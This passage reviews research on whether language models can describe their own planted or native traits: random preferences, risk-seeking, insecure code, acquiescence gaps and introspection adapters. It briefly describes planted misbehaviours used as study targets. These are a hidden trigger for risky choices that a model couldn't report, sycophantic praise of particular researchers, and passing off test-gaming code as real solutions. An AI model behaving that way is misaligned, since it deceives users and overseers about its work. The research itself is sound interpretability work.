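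The researchers trained both models on 5,000 choices, 50 for each decision-maker. Each example included the options and the choice but not the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and the researchers calculated the weights that best explained them. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the intended preferences.

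In separate conversations, the models imagined making a choice and reported only how heavily they weighted each attribute. They couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. The table shows how strongly the reports correlated with the learned weights.

| Who gave the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
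| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row controls for guesses based on common sense. Training might not have fully replaced a model's ordinary preferences, and a model that still somewhat liked high ceilings could have guessed its weight for ceiling height. The original models' reports show that such guesses would have scored very low.

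For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the gain can't come from memorising the right answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people on a similar task is about 0.80.

These results are strong, but the preferences belonged to characters. Although the question asked how heavily "you" weighted each attribute, a model could have answered it by learning a fact about a character, such as that Macbeth likes small condos, rather than a fact about itself.

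### Risky choices and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier trained models to have simpler traits. Some learned to take risks and others to avoid them, from example choices that never labelled either option as risky, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model trained on risky choices that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in deciding between two lotteries. No stock answer could be right for both kinds of model. Another model learned from examples of insecure code and, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, could make the unflattering statement that the code it wrote was insecure.

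Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on smaller open models. The models answered all the questions about risk correctly, and 82% to 85% of those about code, depending on the training method. They also repeated a third experiment, in which a model learns to get a user to say a secret word without saying it itself. When asked about the word, the model answered correctly 66% to 72% of the time for "ring" and 56% to 68% for "spring".

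Many of the questions were easy to guess. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has two possible answers, whereas Macbeth and the other decision-makers have 500 weights in total. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce the accurate reports by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations. The vectors for risky choices produced the trained answer about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the vectors for insecure code produced the trained answer about risk only 10% to 11% of the time, so the models had not simply become self-critical.

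### Behaviour first, report later

A model can acquire a trait well before it can report having it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random preferences on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested the models at intervals during training. They compared two saved copies of the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

| | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights behind the choices |
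|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Although the training included no reports, the model's reports improved far more between the two checkpoints than its choices did. A researcher who stopped at checkpoint 1000 could have concluded that the model could not describe its preferences.

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest, but their reports stayed poor. For two of them, the correlation between reports and choices was negative, which the researchers can't fully explain.

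The delay may occur only in some models and with some ways of asking. In Google's Gemma-4 models, accurate reports either developed along with the choices or never appeared. When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before it answered, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training, though the researchers checked only one training run.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for its existing machinery for verbal answers to use. In Qwen3-32B, the layers that mattered shifted five or six layers earlier between checkpoints 1000 and 3000. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. Training only later layers brought no such improvement, so the benefit didn't come merely from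 changing less of the model.

### A stored fact or a shared cause

Training might teach a model to make certain choices and separately teach it a fact about those choices. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to report the weights as a side effect of training, without introspecting. If so, success with planted traits would be weak evidence that models can report traits they already had, because their earlier training may not have taught them such facts.

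A model's risky or safe choices and its description of its own attitude to risk can have the same cause inside the model, so the two may not be separate. Wang and colleagues left Gemma 3 12B unchanged and trained only a steering vector, until the model consistently made risky or safe choices. It then described its own attitude to risk about as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the model already represents the concept of risk, and that training pushes its activations towards that concept, which affects both its choices and its self-description.

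Pushing a model towards the concept of risk could also make it call anything risky. A subject swap, which asks the model about AI assistants in general, would help to check this. If the model describes them as risk-seeking too, its answer about itself is not specific. The finding also doesn't extend to every trait. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger, it learned the behaviour almost perfectly but couldn't report that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports in their version of the experiment.

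Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of choices and reports about random preferences. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one adapter on top of checkpoint 1000 and another on top of checkpoint 3000. Both adapters learned to choose well, but only the one on checkpoint 3000 also produced accurate reports. The researchers then scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the adapters that produced accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36).

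They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that these models' choices and reports depend on some of the same weights.

However, every accurate reporter was built on checkpoint 3000 and every inaccurate one on checkpoint 1000, so the longer training could explain some of the difference. Within checkpoint 1000, the correlation between similarity scores and report accuracy across 100 characters was only 0.20, and the interval barely excluded zero. The scores also overlap too much to show whether any one model's reports depend on what drives its choices.

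Even if a model's choices and reports share a cause, that cause could be a stored fact, such as "Macbeth likes small condos", which the model uses both to choose and to report. A shared cause would rule out a stored fact that has no connection to the choices. Researchers could test for an unconnected fact more directly by changing the choices without further examples, for instance by editing the weights behind them. If the reports came from such a fact, they would still describe the old choices. Singh and colleagues distinguish stored self-knowledge from a model's monitoring of its decisions as it makes them. To show such monitoring, researchers would need to find a separate process inside the model that represents those decisions.

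### Training models on their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar instead measured tendencies that models already had, then trained the models to report them. They chose the acquiescence gap, which reflects how readily a model says yes whatever the question, because a generic answer would get it wrong. If a model expresses a wish for more power 70% of the time when that takes a "yes" but 40% of the time when it takes a "no", its gap is 30 percentage points. These gaps are barely correlated between models, although overall rates of agreement are strongly correlated.

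The researchers made three sets of training examples from each model's measured behaviour on questions in 151 categories.

| Training set | What the model sees | What it learns to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Several questions of one kind | How often in 100 it would say yes, such as 83 |
| Residual | Several questions of one kind | How far its rate is from the average of other models, such as −17 |
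| Property | A single prompt | A feature of its own response, such as the second word |

The residual set removes what models have in common, so a generic answer can't score well on it. The property set follows the method that Binder and colleagues used to train models to predict their own responses.

The next table covers 40 categories held out of training. It shows how well each model predicted its own gaps before and after one round of training. The two scores after training have the paper's headings. The last row shows how much the training changed the gaps.

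| | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.463 | +0.761 | +0.762 | −0.173 |
| "Tuned self" | +0.934 | +0.949 | +0.851 | +0.719 |
| "Tuned vs. target" | +0.736 | +0.942 | +0.949 | +0.713 |
| Change in behaviour | 0.269 | 0.051 | 0.117 | 0.042 |

The training answers describe the model's behaviour before training, but training changes that behaviour. Llama's gaps moved by about 27 percentage points, so even if it had learned every answer perfectly, its self-description would have been out of date. The researchers therefore measured each model's behaviour again after training. In principle, they could repeat the measurement and training until the behaviour stopped changing. Gemma's behaviour had nearly stopped changing after one round.

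The paper is inconsistent about Llama's two scores after training. According to the headings, its predictions correlated at +0.934 with its new behaviour and at +0.736 with its old behaviour, which was the training target. But Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. They also call its score against its new behaviour a conservative estimate, because they measured that behaviour on only 100 questions. Both remarks make more sense if the two scores are swapped. Qwen's scores fit the text, so the paper may have swapped only Llama's. Either way, Llama predicted its new behaviour much better than the original model had predicted its own behaviour.

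### More typical behaviour and narrow gains

The researchers returned to their main evaluations to see whether the training helped more widely. On DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218 after training on the rate set. But training can make a model behave more like other models, and a generic self-report would then fit it better without reflecting any more self-knowledge. The cross-model mean, which excludes Llama, also improved as a predictor of Llama's behaviour by 0.126. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.092 specific to Llama.

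The same calculation gives 0.289 for Gemma, 0.135 for DeepSeek and 0.065 for Qwen, but only Gemma's figure is convincing. Blandfort and Pawar leave Llama and Qwen out of their fuller DiscrimEval results because the two models' behaviour there was too unreliable to score. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.040, and the rest of its apparent gain came from the cross-model mean becoming a worse predictor. With the residual set, Gemma's specific gain rose to 0.403 while DeepSeek's fell to −0.042.

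Gains on one evaluation did not carry over to others. After Llama was trained on the rate set, the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose from zero to +0.35 for forbidden tools but fell from zero to −0.24 for sycophancy. When Llama could see the exact test items, the correlation for its predictions about forbidden tools fell from +0.51 before training to −0.13 after.

The contrast was sharpest after training on the property set, which raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of single responses from 45.8% to 73.6% but raised the average correlation for its self-reports across evaluations only from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three model families showed the same pattern. A model can therefore become much better at predicting its next response without becoming better at describing how it tends to behave.

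Blandfort and Pawar's tentative explanation is that training can teach a model to report what its activations already contain about its next response, but can only teach it to associate a kind of question with a number when it is asked for a rate across many situations. They suggest testing this by showing a model all the items in a condition at once and asking for the overall rate. If the difficulty lies in combining many cases, this should be less accurate than asking about each item and averaging the answers.

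### Why planted traits are easier to report

GPT-4o's reports of its planted preferences correlated with its choices at 0.54, while plain self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's main study correlated with behaviour at 0.04. But the origin of the traits is not the only difference between the tests. Plunkett and colleagues also asked their models about 100 new decision-makers whose preferences they had not planted. These reports correlated with the models' choices at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, almost as strongly as reports of planted preferences did. Training the models on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70.

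But the new preferences weren't random, so common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports. If a model predicts that Jean Valjean would want the cheaper cereal, it will choose that cereal for him and report that price matters. Another model might well do the same. These correlations are therefore much weaker evidence of specific self-knowledge than the correlations for random weights.

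The simplicity of the planted traits probably explains part of the difference. Five weights determine every choice Macbeth makes, and "risk-seeking" sums up a model that always takes the gamble. The assigned personas in the quine test were also simple to describe. But how often a model gives in to users depends on details of the situation that no short description covers.

Models are also less likely to have stock answers about planted traits. Preference tuning has probably taught assistants to say that they resist pressure and follow rules, but hardly any training would have taught GPT-4o what to say about Macbeth's preferences about ceilings. The models that reported writing insecure code show that a model can still report an unflattering trait, at least when the training is recent and consistent.

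When a model acquired the trait may matter too. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an adapter to make many altered copies of a model describe the behaviour that each had learned. They then tested the adapter on two behaviours that models never reported without it: praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating other people's work normally, and presenting code written only to pass the tests as a real solution.

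When the researchers added these behaviours to a model after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the answers reported them. When the behaviours were already in the model before the adapter was trained, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. The adapter may have learned mainly to report how a model differs from its starting point, which would make an older trait harder for it to detect. The behaviours were the same in both cases, so their simplicity can't explain the drop. But the comparison covers only two behaviours, and even those already in the model came from deliberate training.

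The traits planted in the experiments described here are all simpler than the native traits that models describe badly. Researchers could train a model to give in to users at a different random rate in each of 57 academic subjects, then ask it for the rates. If the model couldn't report them, poor self-reports about native traits would more likely be due to the traits' complexity than to the fact that nobody planted them.
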